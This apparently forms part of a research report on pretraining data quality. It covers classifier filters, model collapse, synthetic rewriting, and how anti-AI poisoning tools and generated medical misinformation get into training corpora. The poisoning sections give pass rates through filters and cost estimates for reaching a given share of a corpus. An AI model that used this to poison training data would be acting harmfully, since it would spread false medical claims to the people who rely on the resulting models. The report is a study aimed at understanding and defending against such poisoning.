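Li and colleagues trained the quality classifier for DCLM-Baseline to tell examples of good text from random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and from popular answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this choice of examples favors instructions and question-and-answer text over encyclopedia or book prose.

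The classifier itself is simple. In effect, training gives every word and pair of neighboring words a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the good examples. If z is the average weight on a page plus a constant, the score is

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The classifier's score is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a page belongs with the good examples. Developers rank all the pages by score, decide what share to keep, and use the score at that point as the cut-off. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline, reports a cut-off of 0.018112 for DCLM-Baseline. A page can therefore pass with less than a 2% estimated chance of belonging with the good examples, as long as it scores higher than most of the crawl.

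FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token educational version of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) explains how its pages were scored. A large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. A much smaller model was then trained to predict those ratings, because running the large one on the whole web would cost too much. The small model reads at most 512 tokens, so the later parts of a long page don't affect its score. Pages that score below 3 are usually removed.

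Neither method compares a page's claims with any outside source. Li and colleagues chose between classifiers by training models on the text each one selected and testing them. One model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the classifier, while human judgments of page quality were of limited use. "Quality" here largely means whatever raises benchmark scores. Godey and colleagues found that, as a side effect, classifiers give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web.

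Some of the good examples are machine-written. OpenHermes is synthetic, and the Olmo team added more assistant conversations, including a million exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Their classifier also affects how often pages are repeated. They divided the web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and within a topic they could repeat the best pages up to seven times. In one example they dropped the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times. A fluent but false page that reached the top 5% would appear seven times as often as an average page that stayed in.

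### Text made to trap or mislead crawlers

Some website owners now feed junk to AI crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested the output of three tools for doing this. Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service that appeared in December 2025, produces new text and code with deliberate errors at every request. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps, which mainly waste a crawler's time with an endless maze of generated pages, so their text is closer to pollution than to poison. Nepenthes picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample of real writing, so short phrases read normally but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages are mostly strings of words, titles and links.

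Three researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found errors in 219 of them, or 68%. One sports report included a baseball team that doesn't exist, and a programming guide referred to a future version of Python as if it were already out. Broken logic was the most common error.

The team then rebuilt four published filtering pipelines and compared the tools' output with ordinary text. Three of the pipelines handle web pages:

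| Documents | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages in English | 33.2% | 46.8% | – |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

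FineWeb's filters removed a larger share of the Poison Fountain text than of the raw English pages, and C4's removed about the same share of both. The Poison Fountain text passed both sets of filters more often than the raw pages as a whole, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English, so the English pages are the fairer comparison.

FineWeb did better because most of the Poison Fountain text resembles technical documentation, not because its filters detected the errors. A single heuristic rule about the makeup of words accounts for 97.2% of the removals, and it removes an even larger share of genuine documentation. FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158 texts in the hand-checked sample, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is small, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that filtering reduced the share of faulty text.

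The fourth pipeline, StarCoder2, filters computer code. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. Among the hand-checked files, 66.5% had errors before filtering and 65.2% had errors after. This test assumes that someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 doesn't collect code from web pages.

### When classifiers rejected the junk

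The low DCLM figures are weak evidence that the pipeline singles out poison, because it also rejected nearly 99% of the pages already in FineWeb. Its 0.1% for Poison Fountain is a single document, and its 0.2% for raw pages is about four. The classifier's scores are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on its own, 42.6% of Poison Fountain texts scored above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

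The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave Poison Fountain text a higher average score than ordinary FineWeb text, 1.21 compared with 1.14. The difference is small, and both averages are far below the cut-off of 3, so we can't tell from them how many of the faulty documents would get into FineWeb-Edu. But the errors did not pull the average below that of ordinary pages.

Learned classifiers did better than heuristic rules on some of the traps. Nepenthes pages passed nearly all of a standard set of heuristic rules, but in DCLM's pipeline the classifier removed most of them. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the archived pages from a blogger's homemade trap, which also strings words together by chance, and C4's kept 63.6%. Only duplicate removal and DCLM's classifier rejected any of these pages.

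The same classifier scored 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the cut-off, even though the pages contain no article. The language filter and the heuristic rules had to remove it. DCLM's classifier also passed Nepenthes pages about as often as ordinary English pages, so it rejected many of them more because its cut-off is strict than because it can detect nonsense.

Filtering by perplexity, the measure of predictability behind Binoculars, is better at catching incoherent text. A perplexity filter passed only about 1% of pages from the Nepenthes trap once the researchers had removed the page code. But Poison Fountain text was more predictable than FineWeb text (median perplexity 31 versus 42), so such a filter would do little about fluent errors.

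### How much got through

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that Reddit users had identified. Nepenthes supplied 495, the blogger's trap 55 and Poison Fountain 14. Another 4,353 came from two sites that Iocaine's developer runs. Visokay's group puts the average snapshot at 1.59 billion usable pages, so the known junk is about one page in two million. The true number could be higher, because Poison Fountain never repeats an error, and a search for its known errors would miss its text on other sites.

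Zhang and colleagues also searched the published FineWeb corpus. In two snapshots with more than 443 million FineWeb documents, they found one of the 36 Nepenthes maze pages that the crawler had captured. The page contains a meaningless sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. At the time of the search, FineWeb's snapshots ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

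These numbers measure what enters a corpus. The researchers did not train a model on any of the tools' output, so they have no estimate of the harm it does.

### Style, variety and truth

Another study helps explain why fluent errors pass so easily. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from below to above the cut-off. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The classifier may be partly right to score the rewritten pages higher, since a clearer page is arguably more educational, but they still contain the original mistakes.

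The researchers traced part of the problem to the ratings the classifier had learned from. Students who scored 100 pages by the same criteria gave them 0.77 points less on average than the large language model did. The researchers had picked these pages because their scores changed most with the rewording, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) question in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* whether classifiers select text that resembles the good examples. They trained small models on progressively stricter selections from a web corpus. Stricter selection generally made the models better at answering school science questions, but with most sets of good examples it eventually made them worse at predicting those examples. With two of the sets, they ended up worse at this than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

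The explanation lies in what the score measures. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of text, it is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x))

where the two terms are how common text like x is among the good examples and in the crawl. Suppose page A has the values 8 and 8, and page B has 2 and 0.5. Page A scores 8/16 = 0.5, and page B scores 2/2.5 = 0.8. Page B ranks higher, although text like page A is four times as common among the good examples. A page can do well simply by being unlike the rest of the crawl.

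Classifiers are effective against junk that is common on the web, such as sales copy and lists of keywords. Rare kinds of bad text may escape because they make up too little of the crawl to be penalized in the same way. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifiers' scores mostly capture style and subject.

Ordinary filters don't penalize a page for being machine-written either. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested standard filters on YouTube comments written by people in 2018 and 2019 and on comments by 35 language models, with short comments joined into longer documents. The filters kept the most text from people and from a varied mix of models. The paper attributes this to variety, since several of the filters remove repetitive or unusually predictable text. Human and machine comments all scored poorly for educational value. The human comments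 had an advantage because the researchers had already removed spam and abuse from them.

These studies support the view that ordinary filters respond to the form of a text and not to its truth. However, if carefully written pages are more often correct, a filter that selects for careful writing will also make a corpus more accurate. None of these studies measured whether that happens. Poison Fountain is an unusual case because its makers combine good form with deliberate errors.

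Some developers try to take accuracy into account. Godey and colleagues had a language model label pages as low, medium or high quality, with instructions that mentioned factual reliability and credible sources. A small classifier trained on those labels reproduced them fairly well, rating only 77 of 1,462 low-quality pages as high. But accuracy was one of six criteria, alongside clarity and grammar, and the labels reflect what a model could tell from reading the page.

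Checking pages with a language model may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues asked six models to find the errors in Poison Fountain documents, the best model's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people's agreement with one another was 0.92. The strongest models of 2026, which were not among the six, might do better, but running them on billions of pages would cost far more than any of the filters in this section.

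For now, the retired nurse's essay on vaccines and autism is about as likely to enter a corpus as an accurate essay in the same style.

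## What happens when models train on the output of earlier models

Detectors and ordinary filters do not keep synthetic text out of a corpus, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Many people expect this to end in model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy caused by repeated training on model output. The effect is easy to reproduce, but its size depends mostly on whether human-written text stays in the training data.

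### The simplest case

Suppose a statistician measures the heights of n people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the results. The statistician then discards the measurements, draws n invented heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. After t rounds, the expected variance is

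original variance × ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, 100 rounds leave on average 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original variance. A few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull up that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the average variance over many runs stays constant. But in a typical run the variance still shrinks, to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds, because gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99%. The center of the curve also drifts, since each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong mean.

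Large samples slow this down. With n data points, the expected variance takes about n rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value, so with a trillion data points it would take about a trillion rounds.

### Why rare material goes first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024) gives the best-known formulation of the problem and identifies three sources of error. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite sample leaves some things out by chance. The model may also be unable to represent the original data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. In the example with heights, sampling error alone causes the collapse.

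Sampling error affects rare material most. Suppose a model copies the word frequencies in its corpus and writes a new corpus of the same size, which the next model learns from. A word that appears k times in the first corpus has a chance of about e⁻ᵏ of being absent from the second. Once a word is absent, no later model can learn it.

| Average appearances in the original corpus | Missing after one round | Missing after ten rounds |
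|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never |

These figures are the same for any large corpus. A real language model can produce combinations of words it has never seen, so its losses would be less abrupt.

Total collapse, in which only one word is left, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the expected number of rounds in this kind of model is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse.

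### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov's group also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation of the model on that output.

When researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m on the output of earlier generations of the model and kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, the damage was minor. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models with 10% real data also trained for ten passes instead of five. Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115, so even the worse models had learned a good deal from synthetic text.

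The models' sample output looks worse than their scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repetition didn't help, and it doubled perplexity compared with the original runs.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which may have sped up the decline. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, so it drops unusual wording at every generation, even if the model has learned that wording correctly. Ordinary sampling sometimes picks less likely words.

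### Replacing old text or keeping it

Web crawls collect new text alongside older text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares adding new data with replacing old data in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples. In each later round, the newest model generates answers for another T examples, which either replace the earlier data or are added to it.

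The first model's test error is σ²d / (T − d − 1), where σ² is the amount of noise in the answers. To get the error of the nth model, multiply that by:

- n, if new data replaces old;
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if data accumulates.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. When data accumulates, the examples added in round i make up only 1/i of the dataset at that point, so their noise has 1/i of its usual influence. Test error depends on the square of that influence.

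Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which alone might explain the benefit. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The multiplier is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

| Model | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
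| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the 100th model, real examples are only 1% of the accumulated data, but the error has almost stopped growing. Training on purely synthetic data can also stay stable if each dataset is sufficiently larger than the last. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), where every fit is slightly biased, the dataset has to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds.

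Gerstgrasser's team then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | 1st model | 4th, accumulating | 4th, replacing | 10th, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, with low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
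| Llama-2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

At a low temperature, a model chooses its most likely words more often. Sampling at a low temperature made the collapse far worse, which fits the suspicion about beam search in the Nature experiment. When data accumulated, temperature hardly mattered.

The small improvements with accumulation don't prove that the synthetic stories were useful, because the later models trained on more data and for more steps. Synthetic data can still do harm when the error has a limit. In the regression, the 100th model has 63% more error than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point, citing a finding that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

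### When a small share limits progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also used linear regression and reached a gloomier conclusion. They mixed real and synthetic examples in a single dataset of n examples. If p is the synthetic share and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones, the test error for a large dataset is about

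σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Removing the second term requires improving the synthetic source or cutting its share of the data to nearly zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

The paper's abstract warns that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough. That is true, but the effect is much smaller than at a share of 25%. With σ² = 1 and c² = 1, the worst quality in the paper's comparison of model sizes, a 1% share adds 0.0001 to the error, and sampling noise is larger than that until there are 10,000 examples per input. A 25% share adds 0.0625, which exceeds the sampling noise after only 16.

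Dohmatob's team also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains from additional data. The researchers predicted that the gains would eventually stop.

These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser's because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error growing without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as the point where more data no longer helps. By the second definition, Gerstgrasser's regression with accumulated data also collapses, since the 100th model has 100 times as much data as the first and does worse.

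The papers also make different assumptions about the source of synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes the source has a fixed flaw that no amount of real data corrects. In Gerstgrasser's regression, the models are wrong only because of random noise in limited data, so starting with more real examples would also improve all the synthetic ones.

Language models also wrote the "real" stories in both groups' language experiments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them in one case and Mixtral in the other. So the experiments can show whether models' output drifts away from the original data, but they provide little evidence about whether it loses the variety of human writing.

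Researchers in this field often disagree over definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in error, a catastrophic rise, a rise without limit, the loss of rare material and the appearance of invented material. In one image experiment, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team used the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

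Schaeffer's group expects that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit in models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data. The group does expect some rare material to disappear, but can't say how much or how soon.

### Adding fresh human text

Gerstgrasser's models never received any new real data, but people still write. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a process in which every round adds both fresh real data and output from the latest model, and nothing leaves the dataset. Let α be the real share of each round's new data. Suppose that, without any synthetic data, the model's error would shrink in proportion to n⁻ᵖ as the number of examples n grows. Wang and colleagues proved that after t rounds the error shrinks at least as fast as

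t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. The error therefore goes to zero for any fixed real share, however small. If the real share is larger than p, synthetic data doesn't change the exponent at all.

A simplified version that ignores sampling noise shows where α comes from. It assumes that real data has no error and that synthetic data has the error of the model that wrote it. A new model's error is then (1 − α) times the average error of all earlier models, and an error proportional to t^(−α) satisfies this rule exactly. Newer models write better synthetic data, but the old mistakes stay in the archive and are diluted only gradually. *Strong Model Collapse* rules out this improvement by keeping c² fixed.

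An error that goes to zero can still shrink very slowly. With a real share of 10%, halving the error under this formula takes 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many with clean data and p = 0.5.

Wang's team tested the idea by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds of about a million tokens each. Without real text, the model's output lost almost all its variety and its perplexity rose, but with 10% real text, the output stayed varied and perplexity kept falling. However, the team kept training the same model from round to round, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading developer that trains successive models this way. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof doesn't directly cover the standard training objective of language models.

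In this theory, the models converge on the distribution the real data comes from, including any permanent bias in it. A stream of human text would protect a model from collapse even if much of it came from antivaccine forums, but the model would learn the claims made there.

In June 2026, journalists including Caswell, in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported that a tiny amount of real data might prevent collapse. Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* said that a single real data point was enough. These reports were based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which Physical Review Letters published in 2026. The study concerns exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss, and it adds the real data point again at every round.

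Preventing collapse has a narrow meaning here. The model's parameters never get permanently stuck at an extreme, but they can still be far from the truth. With m real data points per round and no other correction, Jangjoo and colleagues show that the long-run probability of finding the parameters at a particular setting is proportional to

e^(−2mD)

where D measures how far the model at that setting is from the real data's distribution.

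For example, suppose a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from a million flips it has generated and one new real flip, then repeats the process. Without the real flip, the estimate eventually reaches 0% or 100% and stays there. With it, the estimate never stays at either extreme, but the formula implies that in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With 50 real flips per round, the estimate would be within about 10 percentage points of the true 50% in 95% of rounds. The drift takes on the order of a million rounds in this example, so the danger is remote in any case.

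The same study found that regularization, which discourages extreme parameter values, can prevent collapse in some models without real data. It failed in another model, where only outside data helped. The researchers caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions.

Many models publish text on the web and train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats them as a network in which some models have access to stable sources and others train only on unstable ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a model collapses if its training data traces back, directly or through other models, to one of the unstable models. A model trained only on synthetic text can therefore avoid collapse if the model that generated the text relied on stable sources. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) compares this kind of cross-contamination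 to the spread of an infection.

### Why developers make synthetic text on purpose

Developers began producing trillions of tokens of synthetic text while some researchers were warning about it. DatologyAI supplied the pretraining data for the model Trinity Large, including more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web text. The full mixture held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. If the mixture included all the synthetic text once, that text made up about 40% of it.

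Good web text is limited, and training on it repeatedly brings smaller gains each time. Rewriting it gives a model the same information in new words or in a more useful form, such as questions and answers. Several groups have measured how much this helps.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite pages from Common Crawl, either in clear, well-organized English or as questions and answers. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%, although it varied with model and dataset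 size.

The web text in that comparison was unfiltered, so part of the gain probably came from tidying up junk that any developer would have filtered out. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them original educational pages from FineWeb and half rewritten versions of such pages. They then averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks:

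| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Educational FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as math problems | 15.31 |

Plain paraphrasing gave better results than the FineWeb pages alone but didn't match DCLM, the best web corpus in the test. Changing the format helped more. A generator with 1 billion parameters gave a better score than one with 27 billion when both wrote math problems. Kang and colleagues similarly found no benefit from a 70-billion-parameter generator over one with 8 billion. A larger generator would normally know more, so most of the gain seems to come from how the text presents its information.

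Mixing real and synthetic text also works in much larger and much smaller experiments. At a scale of a trillion tokens, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. Since 25% was the highest share tested for the larger model, its best share may be higher. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of real text. Adding several rewordings of each document made the model better at predicting real text and raised its benchmark accuracy by up to about 5%.

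These gains seem to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, which finds that any fixed share of flawed synthetic data does lasting damage. But its theory assumes that the test data is of the same kind as the real part of the training set. Kang's team trained on raw web pages and tested on Wikipedia and other collections of English text. Rewritten web pages can prepare a model for such a test better than raw ones, in which case adding synthetic text reduces the error. Word frequencies don't explain the result, since the raw crawl's were the closest to those of the test texts.

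The mixing experiments also do not rule out collapse over many generations. Kang's group tested only one round of training on synthetic text and mainly measured loss, which can improve while rare material disappears.

### Rewritten pages and scraped pages

A rewritten page starts from a real document and can keep its facts, including unusual ones. The developer also chooses the source, the format and the share of the training mixture, and can drop the batch if a test model trained on it does badly. In the experiments where models collapse, each generation gets most or all of its information from the previous model, and nobody removes the mistakes.

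Kang's group also tried "textbooks", which a model wrote from keywords or outlines instead of rewriting a page. Training on these alone gave notably worse results than training on ordinary web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook ordinary web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds never did. Much of the machine-written text on the web is probably more like these textbooks than like careful rewriting. The narrow sites about eggs and similar subjects, for example, seem to come from someone giving a model a list of topics.

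Other pages contain information that the model didn't have. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to write up a new product supplies the price and the measurements, and may correct the draft. People also choose what to publish, though a page that attracts clicks isn't necessarily good training material. Wang's group says their theory leaves out this selection and editing, as well as text that people and models write together.

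Of the situations researchers have analyzed, the web most resembles the one where data accumulates and people keep adding new text. Crawl archives keep old snapshots, and people still write new pages. If roughly a quarter of pages are machine-written, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, the share of human-written pages is about 0.76. That is well above p = 0.5, a common rate in simple statistical problems, so under Wang's theorem the rate of improvement should not fall. This comparison is rough because developers train on a filtered selection of the archive, and classifiers that favor the style of chatbot answers could raise the synthetic share well above its level in the crawl.

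When old pages stay in the corpus, rare subjects make up a smaller share of it but do not disappear. If 24% of a corpus is machine-written and none of that text mentions a certain regional craft, the craft's share of the corpus is 24% lower than it would be in human text alone. The loss would be greater if the people who know the craft stopped writing about it, or if filters removed the few pages they had already written.

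## False claims: antivaccine forums compared with machine-written misinformation

The human writing that protects a model from collapse also contains false claims. Antivaccine websites published such claims long before software could write a convincing article about vaccines. To compare human-written and machine-written misinformation as training data, we need to know how much of each gets into a corpus and how strongly each affects a model's answers.

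### What public corpora already contain

No one seems to have published a total for the antivaccine text in C4, The Pile or Common Crawl, or for the accurate writing about vaccines in the same datasets. C4 is the easiest of the three to search, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives its size at each stage of cleaning. The English part of the original crawl held 1.4 trillion tokens, and most of the filters together cut that to 198 billion tokens in 395 million documents. A blocklist of obscene words then removed 30 million of those documents, probably including few antivaccine essays.

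The Washington Post's search tool gives the number of tokens C4 took from any site, so anyone with a list of antivaccine domains could add up their tokens. The total would be a minimum, and for newer corpora it could be much too low, because authors move to other sites. Kaplan (2023), in *Prepandemic Antivaccination Websites' COVID-19 Vaccine Behavior*, includes a picture of Joseph Mercola's announcement of a "Censored Library" on Substack, a general publishing platform. A count of antivaccine domains would miss anything he published there.

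The antivaccine sites of 2019 probably supplied more than 0.001% of C4's tokens, though this is a rough guess based on the size of one blog. Willison, a programmer, reported that his blog supplied 0.0001% of the tokens, and more than 100,000 sites in C4 are larger. It would be surprising if all the antivaccine sites together held less text than ten blogs the size of his.

Ordinary medical writing is far more common. C4's 25 largest websites include the US government's server for biomedical papers and the sites of two journal publishers, Springer and Frontiers. Most of those papers have nothing to do with vaccines, and the number that do is unknown.

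### Two thousand articles for five dollars

In January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues published an experiment on medical misinformation in training data in *Nature Medicine*. They used The Pile, a public corpus that EleutherAI built and used for GPT-J. They generated 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours with a language model, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They then trained models on versions of the corpus in which false articles replaced some of the original text. TechSpot reported that the articles covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

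In one test, the team replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The paper's wording could mean either a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If a clean model produced harmful content 20% of the time, a relative increase would raise that to about 21%, and an increase in percentage points would raise it to 24.8%.

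Kilcher's bots posted nearly as much text in a day, but its share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 200 times smaller. To reach 0.001% of such a corpus, an attacker would need 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles of the same length, which would cost $750 at the same price. If the number of articles matters more than their share of the corpus, far fewer might be enough.

According to NYU Langone, where Oermann works as a neurosurgeon, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not distinguish the poisoned models from the others. This is plausible because if 2 of a benchmark's 100 questions concern vaccines, a model that gets both wrong loses only two points, and an unpoisoned model's score can easily vary by that much between training runs.

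The team also proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of terms with a relation between them, such as "measles vaccine – prevents – measles". Software flags any medical relations in an answer that don't match those in the graph. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in nearly real time. It works with any model and runs on consumer hardware. However, 91.9% is the sensitivity, which doesn't count correct statements flagged by mistake. The graph also has to be kept up to date, or the software could flag a correct statement about a new vaccine.

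The Pile comes partly from the web, so it presumably already contained some antivaccine text, yet adding the generated articles still had a measurable effect. The articles replaced ordinary corpus text, so the result is close to h(b) − h(w), the harm a document does beyond that of the one it displaces. Because the vaccine test used generated articles, it doesn't show whether a million tokens of forum posts would have done more or less harm.

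### Learning what a kind of speaker says

A language model predicts text better if it accounts for who is writing. A post that opens with "Hi mamas, our pediatrician is pushing the MMR again" will probably continue differently from a page headed "Immunization schedule". The model can therefore learn that antivaccine parents say vaccines cause autism without repeating the claim when it writes like a clinic.

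Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, develop this idea. They use "persona" for a cluster of writers who share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. Their hypothesis is that a model infers the persona from the context and then writes what fits it. In a simplified form, the chance of a false claim is

P(claim | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(claim | speaker)

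where the sum runs over the kinds of speaker. Take two kinds, a forum member who makes the claim 80% of the time and a clinic that makes it 1% of the time. Suppose a plain question suggests the forum with a probability of 2%. The chance of the false claim is then

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.6%

If the prompt reads like a forum post and the probability of the forum speaker is 90%, the chance of a false claim is 72%. Adding forum posts that raise the forum speaker's rate of false claims from 80% to 90% increases the chance of a false answer to the plain question from 2.6% to 2.8%. Adding clinic-style articles that raise the clinic speaker's rate from 1% to 5% instead increases that chance from 2.6% to 6.5%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that more forum posts would also make the model more likely to treat a plain question as the start of a forum thread.

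Joshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A simple classifier could partly predict, from the model's internal activations on a TruthfulQA question, whether the answer it was about to give would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on some of the questions, paired with either true or false answers, and tested it on other, factually unrelated questions.

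| Fine-tuning | Truthful on new TruthfulQA questions | Truthful on another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| General trivia questions | 24.4% | 45.3% |

An automatic judge scored the first column and people scored the second. The second column is the better test because TruthfulQA contains surface cues that a model can exploit. In that column, the gain from true answers is within the margin of error, while the loss from false answers is clearly larger. Training the model to repeat popular errors made it more likely to repeat unrelated ones, so a batch of antivaccine posts might also affect what a model says about nutrition or cancer.

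The last test used small models trained from scratch on invented arithmetic. The equations came from several "agents". For each operator, an agent used either the right meaning or the wrong one most of the time. When some agents were right about nearly everything and others wrong about nearly everything, the models could apply an agent's truthfulness to operators for which they had never seen that agent's answers. When each agent was right about different operators, the models could not do this consistently.

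This theory is hard to apply to fringe text. The members of an antivaccine forum may be wrong about vaccines but right about car seats and ear infections, which resembles the second arrangement. The retired nurse's essay is an even harder case, because its style and most of its content match those of accurate writers. A model could still learn to connect the claim with the forum's vocabulary, but it would have fewer signs that the source is generally unreliable.

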